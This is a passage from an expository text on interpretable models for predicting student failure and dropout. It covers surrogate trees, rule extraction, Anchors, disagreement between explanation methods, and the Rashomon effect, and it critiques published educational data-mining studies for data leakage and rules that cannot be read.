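The idea of a surrogate tree goes back to Trepan, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik designed in the mid-1990s to explain neural networks and described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Trepan addresses a weakness of ordinary tree learning, which has fewer cases to learn from as the tree grows. In the 200-student course, for example, C4.5 had data on only 60 students when it chose the question about absences.

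Trepan can create more cases. To choose a question about students with a midterm mark below 50, it makes up students with marks in that range, draws their other values at random, and records the network's prediction for each. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 real or made-up cases for each question.

Trepan also decides which branch to extend next by estimating where the tree departs most from the network:

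```
priority = share of cases that reach the branch × (1 - fidelity in the branch)
```

If 30% of students reach one branch and the tree matches the network for 80% of them, the branch's priority is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the other 70% reach a second branch and the tree matches the network for 95% of them, that branch's priority is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so Trepan extends the smaller branch first. It stops when each leaf almost certainly contains only one predicted class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

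Each question can combine several conditions, as in "at least two of these three: midterm below 50, 8 or more absences, no forum posts". This keeps the tree small but makes each question harder to read. On a task about DNA that codes for proteins, Trepan's trees averaged 10 questions containing 36 conditions in total, compared with 155 single-condition questions for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik judged readability from such counts and did not test it on readers.

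They tried Trepan on four tasks, none of them about education:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned from the data, although the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. On that task, Trepan's tree gave the right answer slightly more often than it agreed with the network.

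### Extracting rules from inside or outside the model

Trepan is a pedagogical method, meaning it uses only the black box's outputs. Decompositional methods look inside the model. Some early ones treated each unit of a neural network as a switch that is either on or off, and generated rules for when it turns on. Craven and Shavlik found that such methods usually produced far too many rules to understand.

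*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses the internal structure of any random forest or boosted ensemble of decision trees to build a single tree that makes identical predictions. But a tree that reproduces the combined predictions of hundreds of others for every possible student may be too large for anyone to read.

Researchers rarely compared the early pedagogical methods with each other. *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021) lists 21 of them, from 1994 onwards. Their developers explicitly compared only three of them with another pedagogical method, and 14 had been tried on six datasets or fewer. Some of the 21 produced more than 100 rules.

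Arzamasov and colleagues compared ways of making up cases for the black box to label. They used 30 datasets, with 100 or 400 training cases each, and in the main comparisons limited the size of the trees and rule sets. Most existing methods did not consistently improve on rules learned directly from the data. With 400 training cases, made-up cases like Trepan's tended to make small trees less accurate. A likely reason is that Trepan draws each feature separately, which can produce a student with 30 absences and full marks for participation. Methods that kept the made-up cases close to real ones did better. One of them, with a random forest as the black box and 400 training cases, made RIPPER's rules more accurate in 490 of 750 runs and less accurate in 258. Arzamasov and colleagues left out categorical features and those with few distinct values, which are common in student records, so the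 results may not apply to schools.

### Anchors: a rule for one prediction

A local rule, unlike a global surrogate, has to hold only for students who resemble the one in question. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method for finding such rules. An anchor is a set of conditions that a student meets and that almost guarantees the black box's prediction, whatever the student's other features.

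To test a possible anchor, the algorithm keeps the conditions fixed, fills in the rest of the record with values from other people in the data, and runs the result through the black box. It measures two things:

```
precision = share of records meeting the conditions that get
            the same prediction as the student
coverage  = share of all records that meet the conditions
```

An anchor's precision measures how often the black box makes the same prediction when the rule applies, unlike a classifier's precision, which measures how often its positive predictions are correct. An anchor for a false alarm can therefore have a precision of 100%.

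We can illustrate the search with the 200 students themselves instead of altered records. "Midterm below 50 AND 8 or more absences" covers 40 students, or 20%. The black box flagged 36 of them, so the rule's precision is 90%. Ribeiro and colleagues required 95%, so the algorithm must narrow the rule. Suppose 25 students have a midterm mark below 40 and 8 or more absences, and the black box flagged 24 of them. This rule has a precision of 96% and a coverage of 12.5%, so it qualifies. If several rules qualify, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest coverage. The anchor gives no information about the other 175 students.

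In tests on data about income, rearrest and loans, anchors had an average precision between 93% and almost 100%, but their average coverage was only 1% to 29%. A reader would therefore need many anchors to understand the whole model. For one model of rearrest, ten anchors chosen to complement each other covered about half of the cases.

Anchors are least helpful for borderline cases. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor listed nine of his twelve features. For a student close to the line between passing and failing, the anchor might repeat most of the student's record, although a teacher has most reason to question these predictions. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method has to divide numerical features into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

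Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to guess a model's predictions, or to answer "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they guessed, while those who had seen one LIME explanation were right 68% of the time. But the anchor group guessed in only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for the LIME group. After a second explanation, the two groups' guesses were about equally accurate, at 87% for anchors and 90% for LIME. On the rearrest data, the groups' guesses were equally accurate after one explanation, but after two the anchor group's were right more often (96% against 73%). The experiment measured whether people understood the model, but did not test whether they could tell when it was wrong.

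### A surrogate tree for a dropout model

Nawae, Chankua and Longsaman (2026), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, applied both kinds of explanation to student dropout. They used 4,424 records from a Portuguese polytechnic, with 35 features covering family background, finances and results in the first two semesters. With AutoGluon, which automatically trains and combines many models, they built black-box models to predict whether each student would graduate, drop out or still be enrolled. The best model, a boosted ensemble of trees, was 89.9% accurate.

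That figure may be too high. There were far fewer dropouts and enrolled students than graduates, so Nawae and colleagues added artificial records, each blended from those of similar real students, until all three groups were the same size and the total was 6,627. They appear to have added these records before setting aside 20% of the total for testing. If so, about a third of the test records were artificial, and many were blended from records the model had trained on.

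A surrogate decision tree was trained to explain the predictions of each of three black-box models. The paper shows one tree, but the text does not state its depth. Fidelity, the share of records for which a tree gave the same outcome as its model, was 77.7% for the boosted ensemble, 76.9% for a neural network and 77.6% for a random forest. The boosted ensemble was wrong for only one record in ten, but its tree gave a different outcome from the ensemble for more than one in five. A teacher who relied on the tree would therefore be misled about the model more often than the model was wrong about students.

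Nawae and colleagues interpret the gap between 89.9% accuracy and 77.7% fidelity as evidence of a trade-off between performance and readability. But fidelity measures how often a surrogate tree matches the black box's predictions, not how well a tree can predict students' outcomes. The article does not give results for a tree trained directly on those outcomes, which might have predicted well even if it rarely matched the ensemble's mistakes. Their ranking of the features that the black boxes relied on also comes from the surrogate trees, so it describes the black boxes only as far as the trees match them.

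One suggested way to raise fidelity is to use a more complex surrogate. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) tested several surrogates for a neural network that scores essays. The closest was a random forest, which reproduced between 81% and 95% of the variation in the scores. Short, readable summaries matched the network less well. But a random forest is also hard to interpret, so SHAP was needed to explain the surrogate.

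Nawae and colleagues used LIME to explain predictions for individual students. Their examples came from all three outcomes, but the boosted ensemble and the neural network made nearly all of these predictions with more than 90% confidence, so the examples reveal little about borderline cases. The article does not report the fidelity of these explanations, although it can be measured for local explanations too. *Predicting student dropout in Saudi Universities using machine learning and explainable AI* measured it with data from 4,560 students and found higher fidelity for LIME than for SHAP. Nawae and colleagues did not show the tree or the LIME explanations to any teacher, so their claim that the system supports intervention is untested.

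### Whether an equally accurate white-box model is enough

If a readable model predicts as well as the black box, the school could use the readable model instead. Its rules would give an explanation that matches its prediction for every student, flagged or not. Rudin's argument against black boxes depends on how often a readable model predicts as well.

Alsubhi, Alharbi and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Feature Prediction Models for Student Performance*, tested this with the records of 250 students at a public university in Jeddah. They trained separate models to predict whether a student would get each grade from A to F. Among the white-box models were C4.5 and CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop and that searches for the best short list of rules. Alsubhi and colleagues ran every model twice, once on the original data and once with oversampling, which adds records of the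 rarer class. The accuracies for the three middle grades were:

| Model | Original data: B, C, D | With oversampling: B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS (white box) | 87%, 80%, 80% | 83%, 74%, 76% |
| C4.5 (white box) | 87%, 79%, 79% | 90%, 87%, 84% |
| Random forest (black box) | 79%, 80%, 77% | 88%, 86%, 83% |
| Gradient boosting (black box) | 83%, 81%, 80% | 80%, 78%, 78% |

On the original data, the white-box models did at least as well as the black-box models for B and about equally well for C and D. With oversampling, C4.5 matched the random forest and CORELS did worse. The original data is probably the fairer test, because Alsubhi and colleagues seem to have oversampled before splitting the records into training and test sets. Copies of the same student may therefore have been in both sets, which would favour models large enough to memorise individual students.

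Alsubhi and colleagues' complexity score implies that the C4.5 trees for these grades contained about 170 to 200 conditions, whereas the CORELS lists had two or three. Both count as white-box models, but a teacher could take in only the CORELS lists at a glance.

The study has other weaknesses. For grade B, one black-box model identified none of the B students and was still 77% accurate, so accuracies of 79% to 87% are less impressive than they look. The features included each student's average, highest and lowest grades, which may have included the grade to be predicted. Three white-box models were 100% accurate for A grades on the original data, which would be easy if the highest grade revealed the answer. Such a leak would help simple models in particular.

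Other comparisons are mixed. Alsubhi and colleagues cite one from another Saudi university in which a neural network had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a decision tree had the highest recall, at 80%. The associative classifier from Turin, which also consists of rules, performed about as well as the best alternatives. However, Nawae and colleagues cite a study of the Portuguese dropout data in which boosted ensembles exceeded 85% accuracy while older methods reached only 70% to 75%. A readable model can therefore perform as well as a black box on some student records, but a school has to test this on its own data, with a model small enough for its teachers to read.

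Even a small difference in accuracy can matter. In the invented course, the black box is only three percentage points more accurate than the rule, but it identifies 38 of the 50 failing students instead of 30, with two more false alarms. A school might accept the 14 unexplained warnings because 10 of those students did fail.

A school can also use the black box only to train a readable model, which then makes the predictions. Arzamasov and colleagues studied rule extraction mainly for this purpose, and Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's. Fidelity doesn't matter to the teacher in this case, because the rules are the model that flagged the student.

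## Data-mining studies: which features the rules show

Many researchers have published rule sets or decision trees learned from real student records. Readers can see which features the model relies on, ask when a school would have each one, and judge whether it is a sensible reason to expect a student to fail. In the studies below, the rules rely heavily on marks. When researchers predict before many marks exist, the rules instead contain background features, such as the mother's education, or counts of activity on a course website.

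### Marks that already contain the result

An early study, *Predicción del fracaso y abandono escolar mediante técnica de minería de datos* (Márquez Vera, 2015), used the records of 670 first-semester students at a preparatory school in Zacatecas, Mexico. Most were 15 or 16 years old, and 60 failed. The 77 features covered earlier school results, family, health, study habits and motivation, as well as the final marks in the semester's seven subjects.

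Márquez Vera compared ten standard algorithms, including J48 and JRip, with an evolutionary algorithm called ICRM, which generates candidate rules and repeatedly improves the best ones. One of the rule sets from ICRM is short enough to give in full:

```
IF maths mark is below 4                              THEN will fail
ELSE IF maths mark is missing                         THEN will fail
ELSE IF maths and English marks are both 4.0 to 5.9   THEN will fail
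ELSE IF humanities mark is missing
        AND motivation is low AND class is not 1J     THEN will fail
ELSE will pass
```

The pass mark is 6, and the school promotes only students who fail at most one subject. A student with marks below 6 in both maths and English has therefore already failed the semester, and the third rule only repeats the school's regulations. The marks also arrive at the end of the semester, too late to help the student. Márquez Vera suggests using the interim marks that teachers report during the semester instead, and adds that predictions without any marks were poor.

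Because the result follows from the seven marks, the single rule "IF at least two marks are below 6 THEN will fail" should have been enough to predict it. J48 cannot express this rule directly because each of its tests covers only one subject, whereas Trepan can count across subjects. With all 77 features, J48 identified only 53% of the failing students, even though these features included every mark. Its accuracy was 93.4%, but a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have reached 91.0%.

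One of the published J48 trees also contains an obvious mistake. For students with a maths mark between 6.0 and 6.4 and an English mark between 4.0 and 5.9, the tree predicts a pass if the humanities mark is between 4.0 and 5.9, and a fail if it is between 7.5 and 8.4. But a student with the lower humanities mark has failed both English and humanities, so the school would not promote them. The likely reason for the mistake is that very few students reached these branches. J48 treated the bands of marks as unordered categories, and it gives a branch with no students the most common class from one level up. An advantage of publishing the tree is that a teacher who knows the school's regulations could spot this error without training in statistics.

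The accuracy figures for the ICRM rules above need checking too. Márquez Vera reports that the rules correctly identified 98.7% of the students who failed and 86.7% of those who passed, with an overall accuracy of 92.7%. This is exactly halfway between the other two figures, which would be right only if half of the test students had failed. With the real proportions, it would be about 88%. Márquez Vera states in the thesis that artificial failing students were added only to the training data, but the test data seems to have contained them as well.

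A version of ICRM that learned from the unaltered records is a safer guide. It identified 56 of the 60 failing students but also flagged about 95 who passed, so its precision was 37%. This figure may not apply to everyone a school would want to find, because the data probably excluded students who had already left. Márquez Vera removed all students with incomplete records, and one of the surveys took place halfway through the semester.

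### Earlier marks as part of the final mark

Marks are more useful if they arrive while a student can still improve. Meghji, Mahoto and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of student degree-level academic performance using educational data mining*, predicted final results in a four-year software engineering degree in Pakistan from marks in the first two years. Each of their 291 records had 34 features, nearly all of them marks. J48 was 90.7% accurate at predicting whether a student's final mark would reach 75%, which about half of the students achieved, and 81.4% accurate at predicting which of four bands the mark would fall into.

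Both trees first split students by their second-year total. In the simpler tree, one rule predicts a final mark below 75% for students who averaged at most 70% in the second year and scored at most 39 in the course SW125. Another predicts a mark of 75% or more for students who averaged between 70% and 75% and scored above 43 in the practical part of the course EL101.

The second-year total is so useful partly because of how the university calculates the final mark:

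```
final mark = 0.1 × first year + 0.2 × second year
           + 0.3 × third year + 0.4 × fourth year
```

Almost a third of the final mark is therefore already fixed when the tree makes its prediction. An adviser could work out without a classifier that a student who averaged 60% in both of the first two years would need about 81% over the remaining two to reach 75%.

The predictions also add little to what the adviser already knows. For 257 of the 291 students (88%), the tree predicted that they would stay on the side of the 75% line they were on at the end of the second year. It predicted that 16 others would fall below the line and 18 would rise above it. These 34 predictions are the only ones that might surprise an adviser, so their accuracy matters most. Meghji and colleagues compared six learning algorithms with each other, but not with the assumption that every student will stay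 on the same side of the line.

The belief rule base that Li and colleagues published in 2026 has a similar limitation, because it relies on grade point average.

### Background features in early predictions

Márquez Vera also studied how early a school could identify students at risk. This part of the thesis used data on 419 students from a later year, 57 of whom failed or left, and added features in the order the school obtained them. Before the semester began, the only features were the students' earlier average and their entrance exam result. With these, the standard algorithms identified fewer than one in ten of the students who later failed or left.

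By the fourth week, the school also had information about the students' families, jobs, habits and physical fitness. ICRM now produced three rules for failing:

```
IF earlier average is below 8 AND works more than 4 hours a day
   AND mother has no postgraduate degree
   AND class is not 1C, 1K or 1O         THEN will fail
IF drinks alcohol often AND smokes       THEN will fail
IF class has more than 40 students       THEN will fail
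```

Together with three rules for passing, they identified 47 of the 57 students and raised 27 false alarms (82% recall, 64% precision). Accuracy was 91%, compared with 86% for predicting that everyone would pass. At the end of the semester, rules that included the final marks made only one error, but by then it was too late for the school to use the predictions. The earlier predictions were less accurate and based largely on students' circumstances, but they came in time to be useful.

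Several of the early features are probably proxies for things the school did not record. The mother's education may reflect the family's income or how much help a student gets with homework. The class may reflect a particular teacher, the timetable or the way the school grouped its students. A label such as 1C may also mean nothing the following year, when the class has different students and perhaps different teachers.

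The third rule has only one condition, class size, and gives a teacher almost no information about the student. It flags everyone in a large class, including those who are doing well. It can also contradict one of the rules for passing, which covers non-smokers who work less than four hours a day. Such a student in a class of 45 matches both rules, and a teacher cannot tell from the rules which one decides the prediction.

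Teachers can still use some of the early features to check a prediction. For example, if a teacher finds out that a student has recently given up a job, they can give less weight to a warning based on the student having one. The mother's education is much less useful. Few mothers are likely to have a postgraduate degree, so the condition hardly distinguishes between students, and neither the student nor the teacher can change it.

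### Clicks and submissions as signs of effort

Online courses provide another source of early information, because the website records what students do from the first day. The fuzzy and ordinary Hoeffding trees that Casalino and colleagues trained on OULAD used 18 features covering demographic information, performance and activity on the course website. The published rules from the smaller fuzzy tree include these:

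```
IF number of assessments is LOW AND student is female
   AND forum activity is HIGH                      THEN pass
IF number of assessments is LOW AND student is male  THEN fail
IF number of assessments is HIGH
   AND number of previous attempts is HIGH         THEN fail
```

Forum activity is a rough measure of effort. The website can record that a student opened a discussion, but not whether they read it carefully or learned anything from it. A student who works mainly from books or with friends may look inactive, and one who is lost may look active because they open many pages in search of help.

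The number of assessments is how many intermediate assignments a student completed. Casalino and colleagues interpret a high number as a sign of steady study. But students who leave the course also stop submitting work, so a low number may mean the student has already left. Casalino and colleagues treated each semester as a single unit, so the number seems to cover the whole course. A teacher who wanted a warning in the third week would have only the first few submissions, and the same rule might work much worse.

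The first two rules also treat men and women differently. Among students who have completed few assessments and are very active in the forum, the tree predicts that women will pass and men will fail. The men in these records may have failed more often, but a teacher would have good reason to object to gender as the deciding factor for an individual student. The rules at least let a teacher see this problem. If the developer removed gender, the algorithm might use a proxy for it that a teacher would be less likely to notice.

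The rules show which features this tree uses, but another tree may predict just as well with others. The ordinary tree relied more on website activity and was about as accurate in the later tests. This tree's use of demographic features therefore doesn't show that they are essential for predicting results on OULAD.

### Why a feature in a rule may not be a cause

A rule shows only that students who met its conditions failed more often in the records. The conditions may have caused the failures, something else may have caused both, or the algorithm may have found a coincidence. Yet researchers often encourage readers to treat rules as explanations of why students fail. Márquez Vera describes the rules as showing which feature values cause students to stay or leave, and Meghji and colleagues write that marks in certain courses directly influence a student's final result.

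A study of veterinary students in Pakistan shows how easily this can mislead. In *The role of demographic and academic features in a student performance prediction* (2022), Bilal, Omar and colleagues used 29 features, including school marks, demographic information and first-semester results, to predict whether each of 166 students on a five-year degree would have a grade point average of at least 3.0 in the final semester. Only 16 students fell short. To make the two groups equal in size, the researchers added 134 artificial low performers, made by blending the records of real ones.

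With artificial students added to the data, a decision tree was 80% accurate and a support vector machine, a black-box model, was 92% accurate. The artificial students seem to have been added before the records were divided for testing, as in Nawae and colleagues' dropout study, so neither figure is good evidence of how the models would perform on new students.

The published rules use school marks in biology, English, Urdu and Islamiat, or Islamic studies. One rule predicts a low result for students with at most 67% in biology, at most 82% in English and at most 78% in Islamiat. The rules for students with more than 89% in biology are stranger:

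| Islamiat mark | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 90.09% or lower | High |
| Above 82.18% | Low |
| Above 91.78% | High |

A student with 85% in Islamiat matches the first two rows, which contradict each other. The second row probably contains a misprint, and the tree may have predicted a low result only for marks between 90.09% and 91.78%. That would still be implausible, because a student with 91% would get a worse prediction than students with 89% or 93%. A range this narrow probably reflects one or two student records, which may have been artificial.

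Urdu appears in only one rule, and there the prediction is "high" whether the mark is above or below 74.31%, so the Urdu mark never changes a prediction. Bilal and colleagues still list Urdu among the four subjects that affect students' performance. The Urdu condition is a practical example of the irrelevant conditions that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev described.

The opposite problem occurs with the first-semester results, which do not appear in the rules. Bilal and colleagues mention that accuracy was only 76% in experiments that left these results out. They do not name the model used in those experiments, but it was presumably not the tree behind the rules, since removing a feature that a tree never uses should not lower its accuracy. A reader who saw only the rules would conclude that the first semester did not matter.

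Bilal and colleagues suggest that administrators could use such findings, after larger experiments, to adjust the admission criteria. However, they also suspect that high marks in Islamiat are a sign of diligence, because science students who do well in other subjects too may simply work harder. If so, favouring applicants with high marks in Islamiat would backfire. Applicants would take extra lessons in it to get in, which would raise their marks without making them more diligent or better at veterinary medicine. The mark would no longer be a useful sign of diligence, and the university might turn away applicants who had spent the time on biology.

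The records also leave out applicants the university rejected and students who left before the final semester. To find out whether a feature causes success, researchers would need a different kind of study. For example, they could offer extra English lessons to a randomly chosen half of the first-year students and compare the two halves' later results.

A rule can still be useful for prediction. A high Islamiat mark could help to identify students who will do well even if it has no effect on them. But it would be a mistake to choose a remedy from the conditions in the rule. If a student is flagged for low forum activity, the teacher should find out why the student is inactive before telling them to post more.

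### When an explanation contradicts educational research

An explanation can also reveal suspicious relations in a model that has no rules. Qiang, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Explainable AI in education*, trained a neural network to predict the mathematics grades of 395 Portuguese secondary pupils from 30 features about their background, social lives and schooling. Using SHAP, they found relations that contradicted established educational knowledge. They had seen a similar problem in an earlier network by Özkurt, in which the father's job ranked as the least important feature and the mother's education had little weight, although previous research had linked both to achievement.

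Qiang and colleagues then changed how their network learned, giving more weight to features that educational researchers consider important and less to others. They report that this improved accuracy by 26.9% over the original network. The improvement suggests that some of the original relations arose by chance in a small dataset, and that looking for contradictions with existing knowledge can help developers find real faults.

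Researchers found these contradictions using SHAP and their knowledge of the literature, so the study is not evidence that teachers would notice similar faults in a set of rules. A feature's low rank is also not always a fault. If the mother's education already provides most of the information in the father's job, a model can predict well without it, even if the father's job matters a great deal in the pupil's life.

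After developers adjust a model to agree with educational research, its explanations will look more sensible to a teacher who knows that research. But the teacher cannot treat this agreement as independent evidence that the model is right, because it comes partly from the developers' adjustment.

### How researchers judge the explanations

All four studies that published rules present them as easy to interpret, but none tested this with teachers. Márquez Vera counted the rules and their conditions, and concluded that a teacher could easily understand them. Casalino and colleagues left involving education experts to future work. Studies of this kind can show which features a model uses and how often its predictions are right, but not whether a teacher would understand the rules, object to an unsuitable feature, or recognise the 27 false alarms among the 74 students the fourth-week rules flagged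 in Zacatecas.

Reviews of the field in the early 2020s paid little attention to this gap. For their 2024 umbrella review, *Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, Gunasekara and Saarela examined ten reviews and found that none discussed any metric for the quality of explanations, although some discussed metrics for accuracy or fairness. They also noted that older studies tended to favour decision trees because people can read them, while newer ones favoured complex models with separate explanations.

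An umbrella review can miss things that individual studies did but their reviewers did not mention. Carvalho, Mattos and Aguiar (2026), in *Model Interpretability in the Educational Data Mining Context*, examined 65 individual studies published between 2017 and 2024, and their results partly change the picture. Eleven of the 65, or 17%, had tried to assess how interpretable their models were. They did so in very different ways:

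| What the researchers assessed | Studies |
|---|---|
| Number, size or complexity of rules | 3 |
| Trade-off between accuracy and interpretability | 2 |
| Fuzzy rules, by qualitative analysis | 1 |
| Qualities of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to differ for the prediction to change | 1 |
| Agreement between a model and a few typical LIME explanations | 1 |
| Whether a neural network updated its estimates of students' knowledge sensibly | 1 |
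| Similarity between a language model's explanations and the researchers' own | 1 |
| Instructors' interpretations of rules, in interviews | 1 |

Most of these measures describe the model or the explanation without involving a reader. One study that assessed rules limited their number because people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. This is reasonable, but a short rule may still be uninformative, like the one about classes of more than 40 students.

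The 17% share may also be too high for rule-based studies in general. Carvalho and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned interpretability or explanation in the title, abstract or keywords, so they mainly found work by researchers who already cared about the subject. Their 65 studies do not include those by Meghji and colleagues or Bilal and colleagues, which included trees but did not measure how well anyone could understand them.

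In the one study with interviews, experienced instructors interpreted rules about pupils learning computational thinking. Carvalho and colleagues report that the instructors largely agreed with the rules and suggested feedback for struggling pupils. This is better evidence than counting the conditions in each rule because it shows that instructors could understand the rules, although it doesn't show that they would notice a wrong prediction.

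## Computational tests: how far an explanation depends on the method

Researchers can also test explanations without involving readers. They can apply several explanation methods to the same model and student and measure how far the results agree. They can also compare models that are about equally accurate to see whether they rely on the same features. Both tests show how much an explanation depends on the developer's choices.

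### When two methods explain the same prediction

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently without either being wrong. For example, the rule from the 200-student course flags students with a midterm mark below 50 and 8 or more absences. One flagged student has 8 absences and a mark of 12.

SHAP starts from the share of the course that the rule flags, which is 20%. Suppose we keep this student's mark but take the absences from other students at random. Since 70 of the 200 students have 8 or more absences, the rule now flags 35%. Keeping the student's absences as well raises this to 100%. In this order, the mark adds 15 percentage points and the absences add 65. The opposite order gives different figures, so SHAP takes the average:

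| Order | Midterm mark adds | Absences add |
|---|---|---|
| Mark first | 15 | 65 |
| Absences first | 70 | 10 |
| Average | 42.5 | 37.5 |

SHAP therefore ranks the midterm mark first. A counterfactual explanation would instead give a small change that reverses the prediction. One fewer absence would be enough, whereas the mark would have to rise by 38 points, so the counterfactual would probably mention only absences. Teachers shown different explanations would focus on different features, but a teacher who could read the rule and the student's values could work out both explanations.

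Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, measured this kind of disagreement in a computer science course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. They developed a neural network using the scores of 177 students from three semesters and tested it on 67 students from a fourth. The course had 42 assessments, and the network could predict from the first few whether a student would finish with a grade below C. After 24 assessments, it flagged 20 of the 67 students. Nineteen of them finished below C, as did five students it had not flagged.

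Lu and colleagues explained the predictions with Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and with DiCE, which generates several counterfactuals for each student. They treated an assessment as important to DiCE if its score changed in a large share of the counterfactuals. They then ranked the assessments by each method and compared the two rankings. One measure was rank agreement, the share of assessments with exactly the same position in both. The other was rank correlation:

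```
rank correlation = (pairs in the same order - pairs in the opposite order)
                   / all pairs
```

With all 42 assessments, rank agreement was close to zero and rank correlation was about 0.2. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.2 means that the methods put 60% of pairs of assessments in the same order, compared with 50% for two random rankings. Rank agreement is less informative because it was bound to fall as the number of assessments grew during the semester. Two random rankings would agree on 20% of positions on average with five assessments, but only 2% with 42. Lu and colleagues also measured the overlap between the assessments each method identified as important, but they compared complete lists, so the overlap was always 100%.

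The two methods gave more similar results for the class as a whole, and both ranked Homework 1 to 4 and Homework 6 among the most influential early assessments. But the rankings for individual students often differed from the overall ranking, and the warnings teachers receive are about individual students.

For each student at risk, Lu and colleagues recommend concentrating on the assessments that both methods identify. If there are none, the instructor chooses between SHAP, for the reasons behind the warning, and DiCE, for changes that would reverse it. The instructor can also check the choice against the list for the whole class. The rule is reasonable, but the overlap depends on how many assessments each method is set to list, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often there was none. The network uses only scores that students already have, so DiCE can only suggest changes to assessments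 that are already over. An instructor would have to turn "a better score on Homework 2" into advice the student could still follow, such as revising that topic. Lu and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with instructors, and they warn that agreement between the methods does not show that an assessment caused the result.

Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) covered more methods and courses in an earlier study, *Evaluating the Explainers*. They trained neural networks to predict success in five online courses from EPFL, a Swiss university, using features such as the share of videos a student watched each week. They explained the predictions for 100 students per course with LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE, and CEM (a method related to counterfactuals).

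The importance scores clustered by method, not by course. In one course on signal processing, LIME gave importance only to features from the second half of the course, while CEM also gave importance to features from the first week. The five methods' top-five lists for this course contained 13 different features, where full agreement would have given five and no agreement 25. DiCE was fairly close to SHAP, unlike in Lu and colleagues' study, so how much two methods disagree in one course is a poor guide to how much they disagree in another. *Decoding student cognitive abilities* (2025), another comparison on student data, also found that LIME's results differed from those of the other methods.

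Disagreement between the methods does not show which is right, so Swamy and colleagues checked the explanations against the signal-processing instructor's map of which weeks built on which. Week 5 required material from weeks 3 and 4, and LIME, SHAP and CEM all gave some importance to week 4 when explaining predictions about the week 5 assignment. Week 9 built on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME's highest scores were for week 9 itself. Those scores may still be accurate, because a network may predict an assignment well without using the earlier weeks, and a faithful explanation should then leave them out.

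A white-box model avoids the problem of choosing between explanation methods, but the developer still had to choose that model over others.

### Many trees for the same students

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. It is then unclear which model we should interpret, as Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) explain in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*.

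Correlated features are one cause. Suppose the school in our example also recorded how much of the homework each student submitted. Students who miss classes tend to miss homework too. Among the 60 students with a midterm mark below 50, the numbers might be:

| Absences | Homework submitted | Students | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | Less than half | 36 | 28 |
| 8 or more | Half or more | 4 | 2 |
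| Fewer than 8 | Less than half | 4 | 2 |
| Fewer than 8 | Half or more | 16 | 4 |

C4.5 now needs a second question for these students. A question about homework and the earlier question about absences would both split them into a group of 40, of whom 30 failed, and a group of 20, of whom 6 failed. The two questions therefore have the same information gain, and the choice between them may depend on something as trivial as the order of the columns in the file. Once the tree contains one of them, C4.5 would prune the other because it would not make the tree more accurate.

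The result is two possible trees, one that uses absences and one that uses homework. Both are 85% accurate, and they make the same prediction for 192 of the 200 students. But they give different reasons for the 36 students whom both flag. A teacher who saw only the tree with absences might conclude that homework did not matter, even though 30 of the 40 students with low marks and little homework failed. A feature may therefore be relevant even if the rules leave it out.

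Kuzilek and Cavuş (2024), in *Rashomon effect in Educational Research*, measured the effect in four OULAD courses. They trained 424 models, from single decision trees to large ensembles, on six background features: age, gender, disability, region, earlier education and how deprived the student's area was. Depending on the course, 232 to 384 of the models predicted passes and failures about as well as the best one, with a tolerance of 0.05. For each of these models, Kuzilek and Cavuş shuffled the values of one feature at a time and ranked the features by how much accuracy fell.

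Some good models ranked the features very differently from the best one. For predicting pass or fail, the lowest rank correlation with the best model was between −0.07 and 0.20, depending on the course. Six features form 15 pairs, and the two models ordered six to eight of them differently. When the models also had to predict distinctions, the lowest correlation was −0.87, meaning 14 of the 15 pairs were in the opposite order. Kuzilek and Cavuş describe their measure inconsistently, but this reading fits their figures best. These are the most extreme cases, and in two of the courses most of the good pass/fail models had rankings close to the best model's.

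Kuzilek and Cavuş also compared their results with a 2019 study by Rizvi and colleagues, who trained a single decision tree on the same four courses. Region and deprivation were the most important features in that tree, while deprivation and earlier education mattered most across Kuzilek and Cavuş's larger set of models. Background features predict results on OULAD less well than website activity does, so some of these differences may be noise, and feature rankings might differ less between models that use marks.

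In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every small tree that is nearly as good as the best one. They ran it on a simplified version of the Portuguese dropout data, with 2,828 students and 19 yes-or-no features. The best tree had four leaves and was 82.7% accurate. About two million trees scored within 0.05 of it on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises size. A four-leaf tree could qualify with an accuracy of only about 78%, and many of the trees are probably minor variations on each other. A school that set a stricter cutoff would have fewer trees to choose from, but probably still more than one.

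Frohnapfel and colleagues define a person's conflict ratio as the share of good models that disagree with the majority prediction for that person. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly split. With the two trees in our example, the ratio is 0.5 for eight students and 0 for the other 192.

### How trees change when the sample changes

A tree also depends on which students are in the records. In the example, two students with many absences failed even though they had submitted at least half of the homework. If one of them had been missing from the records, the question about homework would have had the higher gain, and C4.5 would have chosen it over the question about absences.

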